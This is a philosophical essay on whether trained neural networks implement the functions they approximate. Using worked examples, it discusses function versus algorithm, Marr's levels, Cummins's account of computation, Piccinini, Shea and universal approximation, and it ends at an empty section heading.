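# Do trained neural networks implement the functions they approximate?

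## Functions, algorithms and what a trained network does

An artificial neural network is a computer program whose behaviour depends on a large set of adjustable numbers, called weights. A training procedure repeatedly adjusts the weights until the program's outputs are close to the correct outputs given in a set of examples. After training on sums, a network will often give correct sums even for pairs of numbers that were not among the examples, and it is natural to say that the network adds. Philosophers and machine-learning researchers disagree about whether this is literally true. Some hold that adding consists only in giving the right sum for every pair. Others hold that the network must also reach the sum by the right sort of process, and that correct outputs don't show whether it does. The disputed relation is usually called "implementation", and part of the difficulty is that people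 use the term for both functions and algorithms, which are quite different things.

### Functions and algorithms

In modern mathematics, a function is a set of input-output pairs in which every input has exactly one output, regardless of how that output is computed. Paul Taylor's textbook *Practical Foundations of Mathematics* traces this definition to Peter Lejeune Dirichlet in 1829 and points out that it cannot distinguish between algorithms for the same function, because two functions are equal whenever their outputs agree for each input. Logicians still use a rival notion. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Lambda Calculus* (2012) describes a theory in which functions are rules of computation, and contrasts it with the "extensional" theory, in which they are sets of ordered pairs.

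An algorithm is a series of steps that leads from input to output. *Algorithms for Neural Networks* (Morrison, 2024) uses a small table to show how an algorithm differs from a function. In the version below, the outer columns are Morrison's, and the two inner columns show the steps between input and output.

| Input x | Halfway value, doubling first | Halfway value, adding first | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
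| 1 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| 2 | 4 | 3 | 6 |
| 3 | 6 | 4 | 8 |
| 4 | 8 | 5 | 10 |

One procedure that fits the table is to double the input and then add two, 2x+2. Another is to add one and then double the result, 2(x+1). It would also do to store the four pairs and look up the output. Ordinary algebra guarantees that 2x+2 and 2(x+1) agree on every number, not just on these four, so considered as functions they are a single function written in two ways. The jargon for this is that the two procedures are extensionally equivalent. They differ only in the intermediate step: given 3, one passes through 6 and the other through 4. (Given 1, both pass through 2, so there even a look at the halfway value would be no help.)

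One new input, however, is enough to distinguish the memorised list from both formulas. The list has no entry for 5, where both formulas give 12. If someone extended the list, a tester would need an input that it still lacks. A system's input-output profile is the full pattern of outputs that it gives, or would give, for each input. Although this profile distinguishes 2x+2 from any finite list, it cannot distinguish 2x+2 from 2(x+1), which Morrison considers the main shortcoming of relying on profiles alone.

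Yanofsky's *Towards a Definition of an Algorithm* describes two extreme ways to decide when programs share an algorithm. The first treats every program as its own algorithm. The second treats any two programs that perform the same operation as the same algorithm. This would settle much of the present dispute by definition, since doubling first and adding first would count as the same algorithm. But it does not fit ordinary usage well, because computer scientists treat quicksort and mergesort as two algorithms even though both put a list in order. Between the extremes, there may be no uniquely correct place to draw the line. Blass, Dershowitz and Gurevich (2008), in *When are two algorithms the same?*, describe cases where people can reasonably disagree about whether two programs implement the same algorithm.

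Seiller (2026), in *Mathematical Informatics*, abandons sorting programs into separate categories. He compares two versions of Euclid's method for finding the greatest common divisor. Given 48 and 18, one version repeatedly subtracts 18 from 48 until the result, 12, is smaller than 18, then does the same with 18 and 12, and so on until it reaches 6. The other takes the remainder at each stage, without specifying how. Any program that implements the subtracting version also implements the remainder version, because repeated subtraction is one way of finding a remainder. The converse is false because a program might find remainders another way. One program therefore implements many algorithms, some more detailed than others, and the question "which algorithm does this network implement?" can have several correct answers at once. But not all answers are compatible. Doubling first and adding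 first are both more detailed versions of the instruction "return 2x+2", and neither is a more detailed version of the other.

### What happens inside a network

A network processes numbers in layers. Each unit in a layer multiplies each number from the previous layer by a weight, adds the products and a constant, and applies a simple non-linear step to the total. A common choice, the rectified linear unit or ReLU, turns negative totals into zero and leaves the rest unchanged. Without a non-linear step, any stack of layers would be equivalent to a single weighted sum. One run from input to output is called a forward pass. The network that Morrison trained on the table has one input unit, intermediate layers of eight, four and eight units, and one output unit. Every unit feeds every unit in the next layer, so the network has eighty connections, each with its own weight, to do a task that takes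 a person two steps.

A much smaller network illustrates what it would mean for a network to contain one of the two procedures. It has a single intermediate unit, with a ReLU. If that unit doubles the input and the output unit adds two, the intermediate unit holds 2x. If it adds one and the output unit doubles, it holds x+1. The two networks give identical outputs from zero upwards. Below zero their outputs differ, because the ReLU becomes active at different inputs. For an input of −1, the doubling-first network gives 2 and the adding-first network gives 0. *Quantifying The Limits of AI Reasoning* (2025) generalises this construction by replacing each operation in a circuit of elementary operations with a small ReLU network that computes it, so that the resulting network follows the circuit gate by gate. A network can therefore carry out an algorithm if someone builds it to, but it is in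 doubt whether networks that nobody built in this way do so.

Training usually starts from random weights. The network runs on an example, and a formula called the loss measures how far its output is from the wanted one. A method called gradient descent then calculates which small change to each weight would lower the loss, makes those changes, and repeats. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, stress that because no human wrote a blueprint for the task, researchers typically do not know how the finished network performs it. Mechanistic interpretability is the attempt to find out by examining the network's internal workings. In Morrison's set-up, the loss depends only on the final output, so it does not favour 2x over x+1 in the middle layers. Training also stops before the network is perfect, and Morrison stopped once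 the loss had fallen below 0.1. The target function, which training is meant to make the network match, can therefore differ from the learned function, which is the exact function that the final weights fix, errors included.

### Marr's three levels

The neuroscientist David Marr proposed a scheme for separating questions of this kind, and most writers in this dispute use it or react to it. Marr (1982) explained it in *The Philosophy and the Approach*, using a supermarket cash register as an example.

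Marr's most abstract level, the computational level, covers what the machine does and why. The machine performs addition, which maps pairs of numbers to single numbers, such as (3, 4) to 7. The reason it adds comes from the rules of shopping: buying nothing should cost nothing, the total should not depend on the order of the goods or on whether they are split into two piles, and returning an item should cancel its price. Marr calls it a theorem that these rules define addition. Strictly, they do not single it out, because taking the cube root of the sum of the cubes also obeys all four, but he is surely right that facts about shops, outside the machine, explain why it adds prices rather than multiplying them.

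The middle level covers the representation and the algorithm. A cash register might use Arabic numerals, add the least significant digits first and carry when a sum exceeds nine. With Roman numerals, it would need a different procedure. The bottom level is the physical device. A child with a pencil may follow the same algorithm that the register runs on wires and transistors, and Marr mentions a machine made of Tinkertoys, a wooden construction set, that ran a standard algorithm for noughts and crosses.

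He, Achterberg and colleagues (2024) apply the scheme to language models in *Multilevel Interpretability Of Artificial Neural Networks*. One computational claim is that a model can complete sentences grammatically. An algorithmic claim is that it first locates the subject, then works out whether the subject is singular or plural, and then picks the matching verb. A claim about implementation is that a particular set of artificial neurons encodes the subject's number.

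Writers on AI often reduce the computational level to its "what". *From cacophony to hierarchy* (2026), a paper on AI consciousness, equates the level with the system's input-output mapping and goal. In *The Non-Redundant Contributions of Marr's Three Levels of Analysis*, Bechtel and Shagrir (2015) complain that most commentators have addressed only the "what". They illustrate the missing "why" with a brainstem circuit that turns signals for eye velocity into signals for eye position. The circuit computes an integral because position is the integral of velocity, and computing an unrelated function would not move the eyes to the right place.

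Morrison's table has no such background, so it is a clear but limited example. For language models, Ku, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models*, look for the computational level in the training objective, chiefly predicting the next word or word-fragment. This need not be the function a user has in mind. They report that GPT-4, a model from 2023, counted the letters in a list correctly 97% of the time when the answer was 30 but only 17% of the time when it was 29, presumably because 30 is more common in written text. Testing only lists of 30 letters would therefore have suggested that GPT-4 could count.

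Marr thought that behaviour could also bear on the middle level. He wrote that different algorithms tend to fail in radically different ways when pushed to their limits, and he gave up his own first account of stereo vision because of evidence of this kind. Similarly, the two one-unit networks above agree on every input in the table but give different outputs at −1. The formulas 2x+2 and 2(x+1) can never be distinguished by their outputs, and neither can networks that match them on every input. Real networks rarely match a formula that completely, so their errors can be evidence about the procedure they use, though inferring a particular procedure from a pattern of errors requires further argument.

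### Where the weights belong

The place of a network's weights in Marr's scheme is less clear. Ayonrinde and Jaburi put multiplication by the weights at the implementation level, together with the chips that carry it out, and say this level is already known in essentially full formal detail. For Hamrick and Mohamed (2020), in *Levels of Analysis for Machine Learning*, the answer depends on which system one is analysing. In an agent that learns to play Atari games, the algorithm is a method for estimating the reward that each action will bring, and the network is a way of implementing it. If one analyses only the agent's image-processing part, the network is the algorithm and the processor that runs it is the implementation. *Neural Hardware for the Language of Thought* (2025) adds a fourth level, computational architecture, between the algorithm and the technology, and treats networks as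 an architecture that one could build from many materials.

Hamrick and Mohamed's answer seems the best of these because it explains why the others disagree. The forward pass is a procedure that the chip carries out, and it may or may not in turn implement a shorter procedure, such as adding one and doubling.

In 1988 the philosophers Jerry Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn argued that neural networks were at best "mere implementations" of symbol-manipulating systems, and so of no interest to psychology. *Multiple Realizability and the Rise of Deep Learning* (McGrath and Russin, 2024) replies that this argument conflates two senses of "implementation". In the strict sense, researchers specify the whole computation in advance and map each of its steps onto a physical state. In the looser sense, a network may implement something only partly specified, such as the grammatical structure of sentences,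 and researchers can learn from the network what that structure is. The strict sense can be applied to the table, because 2(x+1) is fully specified, but not to most of what language models do.

### Three claims and four answers

"The network implements 2x+2" can mean at least three things. It may mean that the hardware runs the network's forward pass, multiplying by its eighty weights and applying its non-linear steps. Nobody disputes this, and it is also true of an untrained network. It may mean that the network implements the target function, which maps each number x to 2x+2. Or it may mean that the network implements a particular algorithm for that function, doubling the input and then adding two.

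The undisputed claim gives little support to the other two. Seiller grants that his definition could count the full sequence of a network's matrices as an algorithm, but he argues that such an explicit description is not informative, because an algorithm should be a succinct and intelligible account of the programs that implement it. He also proves, by a counting argument, that the share of programs with a much shorter algorithmic description shrinks towards zero as programs get longer. This result is about programs in general, but training does not pick weights at random, and Seiller leaves open whether trained networks have succinct algorithms to recover.

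Knowing which function a network computes does not tell us which algorithm it uses. Ayonrinde and Jaburi distinguish explanations that only yield the same outputs as the network from those whose intermediate stages also match its internal states, and they call only the second kind faithful. *Whither symbols in the era of advanced neural networks?* (2025) likewise accepts that a system of symbolic rules may correctly describe the problem that human minds solve, while the mechanism that solves it resembles a neural network and only approximates the rules.

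Morrison's paper sets out competing positions on whether a trained network implements an algorithm. One is that it does if its input-output profile matches the algorithm's, including for inputs that were not in its training data. The standard view among philosophers of computation, and in mechanistic interpretability, is that the network must have internal parts that correspond to the algorithm's steps. Morrison holds that it depends on how the network learns, in particular how quickly it learns new input-output tables. Some philosophers and neuroscientists, including Patricia and Paul Churchland, deny that algorithms are a suitable way to understand neural networks at all.

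## Satisfying, instantiating and computing a function

People who say that a trained network "implements addition" could mean that it satisfies, instantiates or computes the addition function, to use the philosopher Robert Cummins's names for three different relations. In "Interpretational Semantics", a chapter of *Meaning and Mental Representation* (1989), Cummins was trying to explain how a mind could work by computing over representations. He started with an adding machine because he thought everybody already understood how one works.

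### The adding machine

Addition maps pairs of numbers to numbers. Numbers are not buttons or displays, so a physical machine cannot literally take in 3 and 4 and give out 7. It can take in a sequence of button presses (clear, first addend, plus, second addend, equals) and respond with a display. Cummins writes g for the function from these sequences to displays. The machine satisfies g, meaning that g's arguments and values are states of the machine.

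To get from g to addition, we need an interpretation, I, that assigns numbers to the machine's states. It might assign the pair (3, 4) to the presses "clear, 3, plus, 4, equals", and the number 7 to the display "7". The machine instantiates addition if there is an interpretation on which

g(x) = y if and only if +(I(x)) = I(y).

We can let the machine run and interpret its display, or we can interpret the presses and add the numbers ourselves. Both methods always give the same number. Cummins calls this the Tower Bridge picture, after the bridge in London. Addition is the upper span, g is the lower span, and the interpretation supplies the towers that join them. The condition also covers sums that nobody enters, because it concerns the display that would normally follow if somebody did.

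Cummins asks us to imagine an adding machine whose buttons are mislabeled and whose display wires are crossed. The machine would still add, and we could discover which state stood for which number by looking for an interpretation that makes the formula true, as an archaeologist who dug up the machine would have to do. Cummins concludes that there is an important sense in which the machine represents numbers because it adds, not the other way around.

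Computing a function, unlike satisfying or instantiating one, concerns how the machine gets from the presses to the display. For Cummins, to compute g is to execute a program that gives output o on input i if and only if g(i) = o. A set mousetrap satisfies a function from trippings to snappings without executing a program. Planets don't compute their orbits either, though a missile sometimes computes its trajectory. A cook following a recipe for hollandaise sauce also executes a program, whose steps are things the cook already knows how to do, such as adding three eggs to the bowl.

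The cook's eggs do not stand for anything, so the cook is computing without instantiating a mathematical function. It also seems possible to instantiate a function without computing anything. If someone pours 200 millilitres of water and then 300 into a measuring jug, the level will show the sum. The jug instantiates addition, at least for small quantities, but it is hard to see what program it executes.

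### How much work the interpretation may do

As it stands, the formula for instantiation is too easy to meet. Suppose we interpret each display as the product of the two numbers entered. After we enter "two plus two", the display "4" means 4, and after "one plus three", the same display means 3. On this interpretation the adding machine multiplies, but we have done the multiplying ourselves and ignored the display. Cummins calls this cheating. He wants the interpretation to be "direct", so that the system produces the answer with very little help from the interpretation.

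He admits that he cannot define directness. Forbidding every interpretation that involves calculation would be too strict, because someone used to decimal notation has to calculate to read an adding machine that works in base 3, and such a machine surely adds. He argues instead that the standard explanation of adding machines is correct and presupposes a suitable notion of interpretation, so there must be one. He leaves it to others to fill this gap or to show that it is serious enough to defeat his account.

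The problem is real, and a less contrived interpretation than the one above shows it. If each numeral n is read as the number 2ⁿ, the presses for 3 and 4 stand for 8 and 16, and the display "7" stands for their product, 128. This interpretation uses the display, and slide rules multiply on much the same principle. It seems fair to say that an adding machine with suitable labels multiplies powers of two. Cummins grants that adding machines simulate other functions besides addition, but he denies that this undermines the explanation of how they add. Still, any claim about which function a device instantiates is relative to an interpretation. Hilary Putnam and John Searle took this dependence much further, arguing that almost any physical system could count as performing any computation.

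### A network trained to add

For a network to add two single digits, someone has to choose how to present the digits to it. Programmers often use a one-hot encoding, with ten input units for each digit. To enter 3 and 4, they set the "3" unit in the first group and the "4" unit in the second group to 1, and all the others to 0. Nineteen output units stand for the possible sums from 0 to 18, and the unit with the highest value gives the answer. Programmers could instead use two input units, set to 0.3 and 0.4, and one output unit whose value they round to the nearest tenth.

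Cummins's relations carry over to this case, but they require two interpretations because the values of a network's units are numbers, not physical states. The chip satisfies a function that relates its electrical states. The first interpretation maps those states to the values of the units, which gives us the learned function. The second, the encoding, maps the values of the units to digits and sums.

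| Claim about the network | What has to be true | What evidence bears on it |
|---|---|---|
| It satisfies a function from input states to output states | Each input state regularly causes a certain output state | Outputs identify the function, and it is hardly in doubt that there is one |
| It instantiates addition | Under a fixed encoding, the output for every pair stands for the sum | Outputs alone, if the tests cover every pair |
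| It computes its function | It executes a program for that function | Its intermediate states and the causal links between them |

There are only a hundred pairs of single digits, so a tester can try them all and determine from the outputs whether this network instantiates addition. If a network is supposed to add numbers of any size, the tester can try only a sample. The tester should also fix the encoding before looking at the results. Taking the output unit with the highest value as the network's answer is fair, because the tester can do it without knowing the sum.

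The outputs do not settle the claim about computing, because two networks can give the same answers by different steps. For example, someone could build two networks by hand, both with the one-hot encoding. The first has a hundred intermediate units, one for each pair of digits. The unit for (3, 4) adds the values of the input units for a first digit of 3 and a second digit of 4, subtracts 1 and applies a ReLU, which gives 1 for that pair and 0 for every other. It then passes its 1 to the output unit for 7. The second network has only one intermediate unit. Its weight from each input unit equals the digit that unit stands for, so it holds 7 when the input is (3, 4). The output unit for each possible sum k multiplies this value by 2k and subtracts k². For (3, 4), the result is 49 for k = 7, 48 for k = 6 and k = 8, and less for all the others.

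Both networks give the right answer for all hundred pairs. Strictly speaking, they satisfy different functions, because the winning output unit has the value 1 in the first network and 49 in the second. But they instantiate the same function, and someone who sees only the answers cannot tell which network gave them, even though one contains a list of sums and the other contains a unit that holds the sum.

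### Steps within steps

Whether either network executes a program depends on what execution involves, which Cummins explains only briefly. A program has steps, each with its own function from inputs to outputs, and a system executes the program by satisfying the steps. A natural objection is that computing a function then amounts to satisfying several smaller ones. If an adding machine merely satisfies each of its steps, as the mousetrap satisfies its function, then saying that the machine computes g seems only to describe in more detail how it satisfies g.

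Cummins accepts part of this, writing that program execution "reduces to step satisfaction", but he adds a requirement of causal order. When the value of one step is an argument for another, performing the first step causes the machine to perform the second, and no separate controller has to keep the steps in order. If we draw the program as a flow chart and read the arrows as causation, a system executes the program when the chart gives "the (or a) causal structure of the system". Satisfying each step is therefore not enough. Three unconnected devices in three rooms might satisfy the three steps of a program without anything executing the program.

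I take this to answer the charge that computing is only satisfying under another name.

But the words "or a" allow one system to have several causal structures, and then it is unclear why the mousetrap does not compute. The mouse moves the trigger, the trigger frees the bar, and the spring brings the bar down. Each event leads to the next, like the boxes in a flow chart. An orbit has no such natural steps, but one could divide it into seconds and treat the planet's position and velocity at each second as the argument for the next. Cummins needs to count the trap as one step and the adding machine as many, but causal order does not determine how finely to divide a process.

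One place to stop is at steps like those in the recipe, which the cook can do without being told how. A processor likewise has a fixed set of basic instructions. The closest equivalents in a trained network are the multiplications, additions and ReLUs of the forward pass, but an untrained network performs those too, so they cannot be what distinguishes a network that adds from one that doesn't.

Shagrir argues in *The Nature of Physical Computation* (2022) that steps do not help at all to distinguish computing from other physical processes. His central example is a device that Itamar Pitowsky described in 1990. Two removable insulating barriers divide a container into three equal sections. If the sections start at 10, 20 and 60 degrees and we remove both barriers together, the container settles at the average, 30 degrees. If we remove only the first barrier, the first two sections settle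 at 15 degrees, and removing the second then brings the whole container to 30.

On Cummins's account, the slower procedure looks like the beginning of a computation because it has two steps. Shagrir asks whether the faster one is a computation too. If it is not, then whether the device computes an average depends on whether we lift the barriers one at a time, which he finds absurd. If it is, then it is hard to see why boiling water and tornadoes are not computations as well, and the appeal to steps has failed to separate computations from other physical processes. He allows that steps may help to distinguish digital from analogue computation, or one style of explanation from another.

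Shagrir is probably right that the number of steps is a poor guide to what counts as computation. But the difference between the two procedures still matters when we ask which algorithm the device runs. In the slower procedure, a thermometer would at some point show the average of the first two numbers, and the final temperature depends on that intermediate state. The faster procedure has no such state. The claim that the device averages two numbers and then brings in the third is therefore true of the slower procedure but not the faster one, even though the final readings are identical.

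The network with a single intermediate unit can also be described at several levels of detail. As a whole, it satisfies one function. Layer by layer, it finds the sum and then picks the matching output unit. Operation by operation, it carries out thirty-nine multiplications along with some additions and subtractions. All three descriptions are true, which fits Seiller's view that one program implements several algorithms in different degrees of detail. We may not need to choose one level as the right one. But if we don't, "the network computes addition", in Cummins's sense of "compute", conveys very little until the speaker specifies which program the network is meant to execute.

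### Letting the explanation decide

Some philosophers of cognitive science think that the grain depends on what we are trying to explain. They agree that merely satisfying a computable function is different from truly computing it, but they do not expect the formal theory of computation to explain the difference, because it deals with abstract machines and does not specify which states of a brain or a chip matter. They think only the practical side of explanation can connect the formal notion to an empirical theory. Cognitive science tries to explain particular capacities by the functions of the states behind them, and they say that whether something is a true computation depends on its place in such an explanation.

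This fits the way people choose a grain. An engineer looking for a fault in a chip needs to know about transistors, while a researcher who wants to know why a network gets sums wrong whenever there is a carry needs a much coarser description. Some explanations may need no steps at all, such as those Egan calls function-theoretic in *Function-Theoretic Explanation and Neural Mechanisms*. An explanation of this kind names the mathematical function a system computes (in a looser sense than Cummins's) and shows how computing it amounts to having the capacity being explained.

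The pragmatic view risks making computation a matter of taste. Piccinini (2007), in *Computing Mechanisms*, holds that whether a system performs a particular computation is a matter of fact, but he also offers a way to reconcile this with the role of our interests. A heart pumps blood, and it also makes noises that help doctors with diagnosis. Which of these we mention depends on what we want to explain, but the heart makes the same noises whether or not anybody is listening. Similarly, a researcher's interest in carries does not determine whether the network computes them. The pragmatic view seems correct if it is only that our interests select the question, but if they also fixed the answer, there would be little point in studying a network's insides.

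### Computing without a program

Piccinini also thinks that Cummins was wrong to tie computing to programs. Computer scientists distinguish machines that follow a fixed routine from the far more powerful machines that can take in a program and execute it. If computing requires a program in their sense, many simple machines that everyone regards as computing do not compute. Cummins holds that following steps a program could describe is enough, which counts the simple machines as computing but loses the distinction between the two kinds of machine. Piccinini also denies that executing a program is sufficient for computing. Some automatic looms execute programs, but he thinks they do not compute, because they perform the same operations whatever the properties of the thread.

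Piccinini's *Connectionist Computation* (2007) sets out three claims that cannot all be true: that typical neural networks compute, that computing requires executing a program, and that these networks do not execute programs. According to Piccinini's blog post of the same name, Martin Roth argued in 2005 that at least some networks do execute programs. One can defend this view by saying that the program's functional structure is what matters, and that a network might preserve it without going through the steps one after another. Piccinini prefers to give up the claim that computing requires executing a program.

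His replacement starts from mechanisms, which are systems whose parts have functions and whose organisation explains what the whole can do. ("Function" here is meant as in "the function of the heart is to pump", not in the mathematical sense.) A computing mechanism is one whose function is to produce output strings from input strings, and possibly from its own internal states, according to a general rule. A string is an ordered series of digits, and a digit is a state that belongs to one of a finite number of types, each of which the mechanism treats differently. The rule must apply to all the relevant strings, and its output must depend on which digits a string contains and in what order.

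On this definition, planets do not compute, because they are not organised parts with functions, and the solar system does not process inputs into outputs. The digestive system has parts with functions, but it does not compute either, because it reduces food to a fairly uniform mass, mostly regardless of the order of the bites. A truly random number generator produces a string of digits, but it does not compute them, because no rule determines which digit comes next. As Piccinini concedes, the boundary remains vague for very simple devices, since almost anything with two kinds of input and one output resembles a logic gate, the elementary component of a digital circuit.

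Most artificial neural networks pass the test. The values of their units may vary continuously, but people treat them as inputs and outputs only when they are close to certain standard values, which act as digits. A layer of input or output units then forms a string. By this standard, the one-hot adding network computes because its job is to turn strings for pairs of digits into strings for their sums, even if nobody finds a program inside it.

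Piccinini (2008), in *Some neural networks compute, others don't*, builds on this to divide networks into three groups. Many networks compute, and some of these do so classically, including ordinary digital computers, which he regards as very large networks of logic gates. Others compute non-classically, and a third group, which may well include brains, does not compute at all. The 2007 definition suggests how a network could fail to compute. Piccinini excludes analogue computers because they manipulate continuous quantities rather than strings of digits, and the definition would also exclude a network whose inputs and outputs were continuous in the same way.

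This is a more workable test than Cummins's, but we learn less when a network passes it. A digital circuit that adds two four-digit binary numbers adds the first pair of digits, feeds any carry into the second pair, and so on, so we can explain the whole computation by the simpler computations of its parts. Piccinini says that typical neural networks cannot be explained this way and calls them "computationally primitive". If that were true of every trained network, looking inside one for an algorithm would be a mistake, but the definition does not imply that it is. The hand-built network with a single intermediate unit divides quite naturally into a part that finds the sum and a part that selects the matching output. Whether training produces networks that divide like this is an empirical question.

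### Dispositions and rules

Shea (2021), in *Moving beyond content-specific computation in artificial neural networks*, describes a basic deep network as a large collection of input-output dispositions. Training on pictures, for example, gives it a disposition to respond to one range of images with "train" and to another with "cherry", and a single set of weights has to accommodate all of these dispositions. Shea thinks that such a network still performs computations, typically of a kind he calls content-specific.

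A content-specific step gives appropriate results only because of what its particular inputs and outputs represent. The step from a certain arrangement of shapes to "train" works because images with that arrangement tend to show trains, and it doesn't determine what the network should do with a picture of a cherry. By contrast, a system that can infer "Socrates is mortal" from "All men are mortal" and "Socrates is a man" should apply the same procedure to premises about meerkats. Shea calls this procedure non-content-specific because it is uniform and does not depend on the subject matter.

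Shea's claim is about patterns of activity across whole layers, because that is the level at which training fits the network to its task. At the level of individual units, the forward pass treats every input in the same way, and the chip underneath is just as uniform. Shea's choice of level at least answers the question of grain that Cummins left open, and he gives a reason for it. His account also does not reduce the network to a table of stored answers, because several later steps can reuse the result of an early one, and a plain table has nothing equivalent.

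Shea says that how far real networks fit the description is an empirical matter. He cites Güçlü and van Gerven's analysis of an image-classifying network, in which successive layers went from edges and blobs to shapes and textures and then to parts of objects. This suggests that the network has learned to map particular patterns of edges to particular shapes. But he also mentions evidence that some components of Transformers, the networks behind current language models, perform relatively uniform operations, such as attending to whichever word is the object of a sentence.

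Addition is an interesting test of this distinction because the target function is uniform. The rule that gives 3 + 4 also gives 3 + 5, whereas knowing what a network should do with trains doesn't help determine what it should do with cherries. A network can nevertheless produce the right sums by either style of computation. The hand-built network with a hundred intermediate units has a separate disposition for each pair, and if someone deleted the unit for (3, 4), it would still get the other ninety-nine right. The network with one intermediate unit mixes the two styles. It has a specific weight for each digit, which in effect converts the digit into a quantity, and it then treats all quantities alike.

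If training had left out the pair (3, 4), nothing in training would have given a network of the first sort a unit for it. Correct answers on pairs missing from the training data are therefore some evidence against a separate disposition for each pair, even though they are only outputs. They do not show which uniform procedure the network uses instead, or whether it uses several procedures that each cover part of the range.

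## Which function a network has when it only approximates one

The two hand-built adding networks instantiate addition exactly. When a trained network's outputs are continuous numbers, its learned function usually differs at least slightly from the target function. Saying that the network "approximates" the target means little unless we also specify which inputs we compare them on and how large a difference we allow.

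### A worked example

The network below is an invention, small enough to check by hand. It has one input x, two intermediate units with ReLUs, and one output:

f(x) = 2.02 · ReLU(x) − 1.9 · ReLU(x − 5) + 1.96

| Input x | Target 2x+2 | Network's output | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 3.98 | −0.02 |
| 2 | 6 | 6.00 | 0 |
| 3 | 8 | 8.02 | 0.02 |
| 4 | 10 | 10.04 | 0.04 |
| 50 | 102 | 17.46 | −84.54 |

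The network's mean squared error on the four pairs in Morrison's table is 0.0006. The second intermediate unit stays at zero until the input passes 5. After that it cancels most of the first unit's slope, so the output rises by only 0.12 each time the input increases by 1.

More training on the same four pairs would not fix this. The second unit outputs zero for all of them, so a small change to its weights doesn't change the loss, and gradient descent leaves those weights at their random starting values. Another training run with different starting values could produce a network that matches this one from 1 to 4 but gives a quite different answer at 50.

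The network's outputs, rounded to the nearest whole number, equal 2x+2 for every whole number from 0 to 5, but at 6 the rounded output is 12 instead of 14. Rounding is a fair encoding, like picking the highest output unit, so under rounding the network instantiates 2x+2 restricted to the first six inputs.

Without rounding, we can say that the network approximates 2x+2 to within 0.04 between 1 and 4. But on that interval it also approximates 2.02x+1.96 with no error at all, along with infinitely many other functions that stay close to it there and go their own way elsewhere. Nor can "approximates" mean "has the same function as, near enough". One function may be within 0.04 of a second, and the second within 0.04 of a third, while the first and third are 0.08 apart. Sameness doesn't wear away like this along a chain. (The same problem of tolerance affects approximate causal abstraction, where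 a network's internal states match an algorithm's steps only within some margin.)

Writers on machine learning often fail to distinguish the target function from the learned function. Buijsman, in *Machine Learning models as Mathematics*, argues that machine-learning systems are best thought of as abstract mathematical objects. When he discusses methods that explain an image classifier's output by finding the pixels with the steepest gradient, he calls the function both "implemented" and "approximated" in the same sentence. These methods use the gradient of the learned function. In the example, the learned function's slope is 2.02 at 3, close to the target's slope of 2, but 0.12 at 50. Explaining why the network returned 17.46 requires the slope of 0.12, which cannot be derived from the target function.

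### What the universal approximation theorem guarantees

People sometimes cite a theorem as proof that networks can compute anything. In 1989 George Cybenko, Ken-ichi Funahashi, and Kurt Hornik with two colleagues each published a version of it. Suppose that f is a continuous function on a closed and bounded region, such as all inputs between 0 and 1. Choose any error ε greater than zero. Then there is a network g with a single intermediate layer such that

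|f(x) − g(x)| < ε for every x in the region.

The network needs enough units, with the number depending on f and ε, and a suitable non-linear step. For networks with one intermediate layer, any continuous step that is not a polynomial will do. Kratsios, Brugiapaglia and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Foundations of Deep Learning*, prove a more general version for a very broad class of designs, including Transformers. In their result, a class of networks can approximate every continuous function on a bounded cube if and only if it contains a step whose graph is not a straight line or flat plane. They conclude that approximation power is a baseline and no reason to prefer one design to another.

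For ReLUs and functions of one variable, the theorem holds because each unit lets the output line change direction at one point. Ten units can therefore produce ten straight segments between 0 and 1. If the segments join evenly spaced points on the curve x², the line is never more than 0.0025 away from the curve. With a hundred segments, the largest gap is 0.000025. The network is in effect a list of heights joined by straight lines, and no part of it multiplies x by itself.

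This network also shows why the region has to be bounded. Beyond 1, the last of its ten segments continues in a straight line, reaching 18.1 at 10, where x² is 100. No ReLU network of this kind can stay close to x² over all numbers, because it has finitely many segments and the last one is straight. Two units are enough, however, to produce 2x+2 exactly for every number, as 2 · ReLU(x) − 2 · ReLU(−x) + 2. The worked example also has two intermediate units, so a network of its size can compute the function exactly, but training on the table might not find it.

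The theorem proves that suitable weights exist, but it doesn't cover training or data, and gradient descent may not reach those weights. Velez-Ginorio, Amin and colleagues (2025), in *Compiling to linear neurons*, describe such theorems as identifying the functions that a network "can learn to approximate", which is a natural reading but too strong. They also point out that the constructions in the proofs are hard to use in practice, which is one reason people train networks instead of building them from the theorem.

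### Networks compiled from a program

Recent work on compiling gives an example of a guarantee about the steps a network takes. *Quantifying The Limits of AI Reasoning* criticizes approximation theory for treating functions simply as input-output maps and ignoring the elementary computations that produce them. The paper converts a circuit into a ReLU network gate by gate. The number of neurons grows with the number of gates, and the network's wiring has roughly the same shape as the circuit's. We know which steps the network takes because the person who compiled it built them in.

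Kratsios and colleagues' 2026 theorem shows that a circuit that computes a function to within an error of ε can be converted into a network that computes it to within 2ε. The circuit sets limits on the network's depth, width and number of non-zero weights. Classical theory instead estimates the network's size from the function's smoothness, which makes the square root as hard as a typical path of Brownian motion, the jagged track of a randomly jostled particle. By this estimate, both need a number of units proportional to 1/ε², so an answer ten times as accurate needs a hundred times as many. Counting the operations in a procedure for square roots lowers the square root's estimate to 1/ε. How hard a function is for a network therefore depends partly on whether there is a short way to calculate it, which may not be clear from a list of its values.

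Velez-Ginorio and colleagues ask when neural networks implement discrete algorithms, and answer for Cajal, a small programming language they designed, whose data are the values true and false. Its programs compile to linear units, which only multiply by weights and add. Most of the difficulty is in encoding the values as numbers. If true is 2 and false is 5, no linear unit can turn both values into true, because a weight that leaves 2 at 2 must be 1, and it leaves 5 at 5. If true is the pair (1, 0) and false is (0, 1), one grid of weights turns both values into true, and another swaps the two numbers, which gives "not". The paper includes a proof that the compiled units give the same result as the program.

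In one experiment with images of handwritten digits, the network had to return a 1 unchanged and transform any other digit into a 1. The researchers programmed the "if … then … else" in advance, and the network learned through training how to recognise a 1 and how to produce one. Networks with programmed parts learned faster and from less data. A proof supports the claim that such a network implements a conditional, but there is no such proof for the rest of the network. One reason the paper gives for programming networks directly is that researchers lack control over which algorithms ordinary training finds.

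According to *Quantifying The Limits of AI Reasoning*, a compiled network can also reproduce the circuit with no rounding error when it runs on a digital computer. A large enough network could also give exact outputs by storing a table of every input and output, because a digital computer can represent only finitely many numbers. Unlike the table, the compiled network has the circuit's structure as well as its outputs.

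The match also includes overflow, which happens when a result is too large for the machine to store. A computer that stores whole numbers in eight bits can hold only those from 0 to 255. If it drops the bits that don't fit, then 2x+2 comes out as 0 when x is 127. A network that copied this machine perfectly would also output 0 for that input.

### Plus, quus and machines that break

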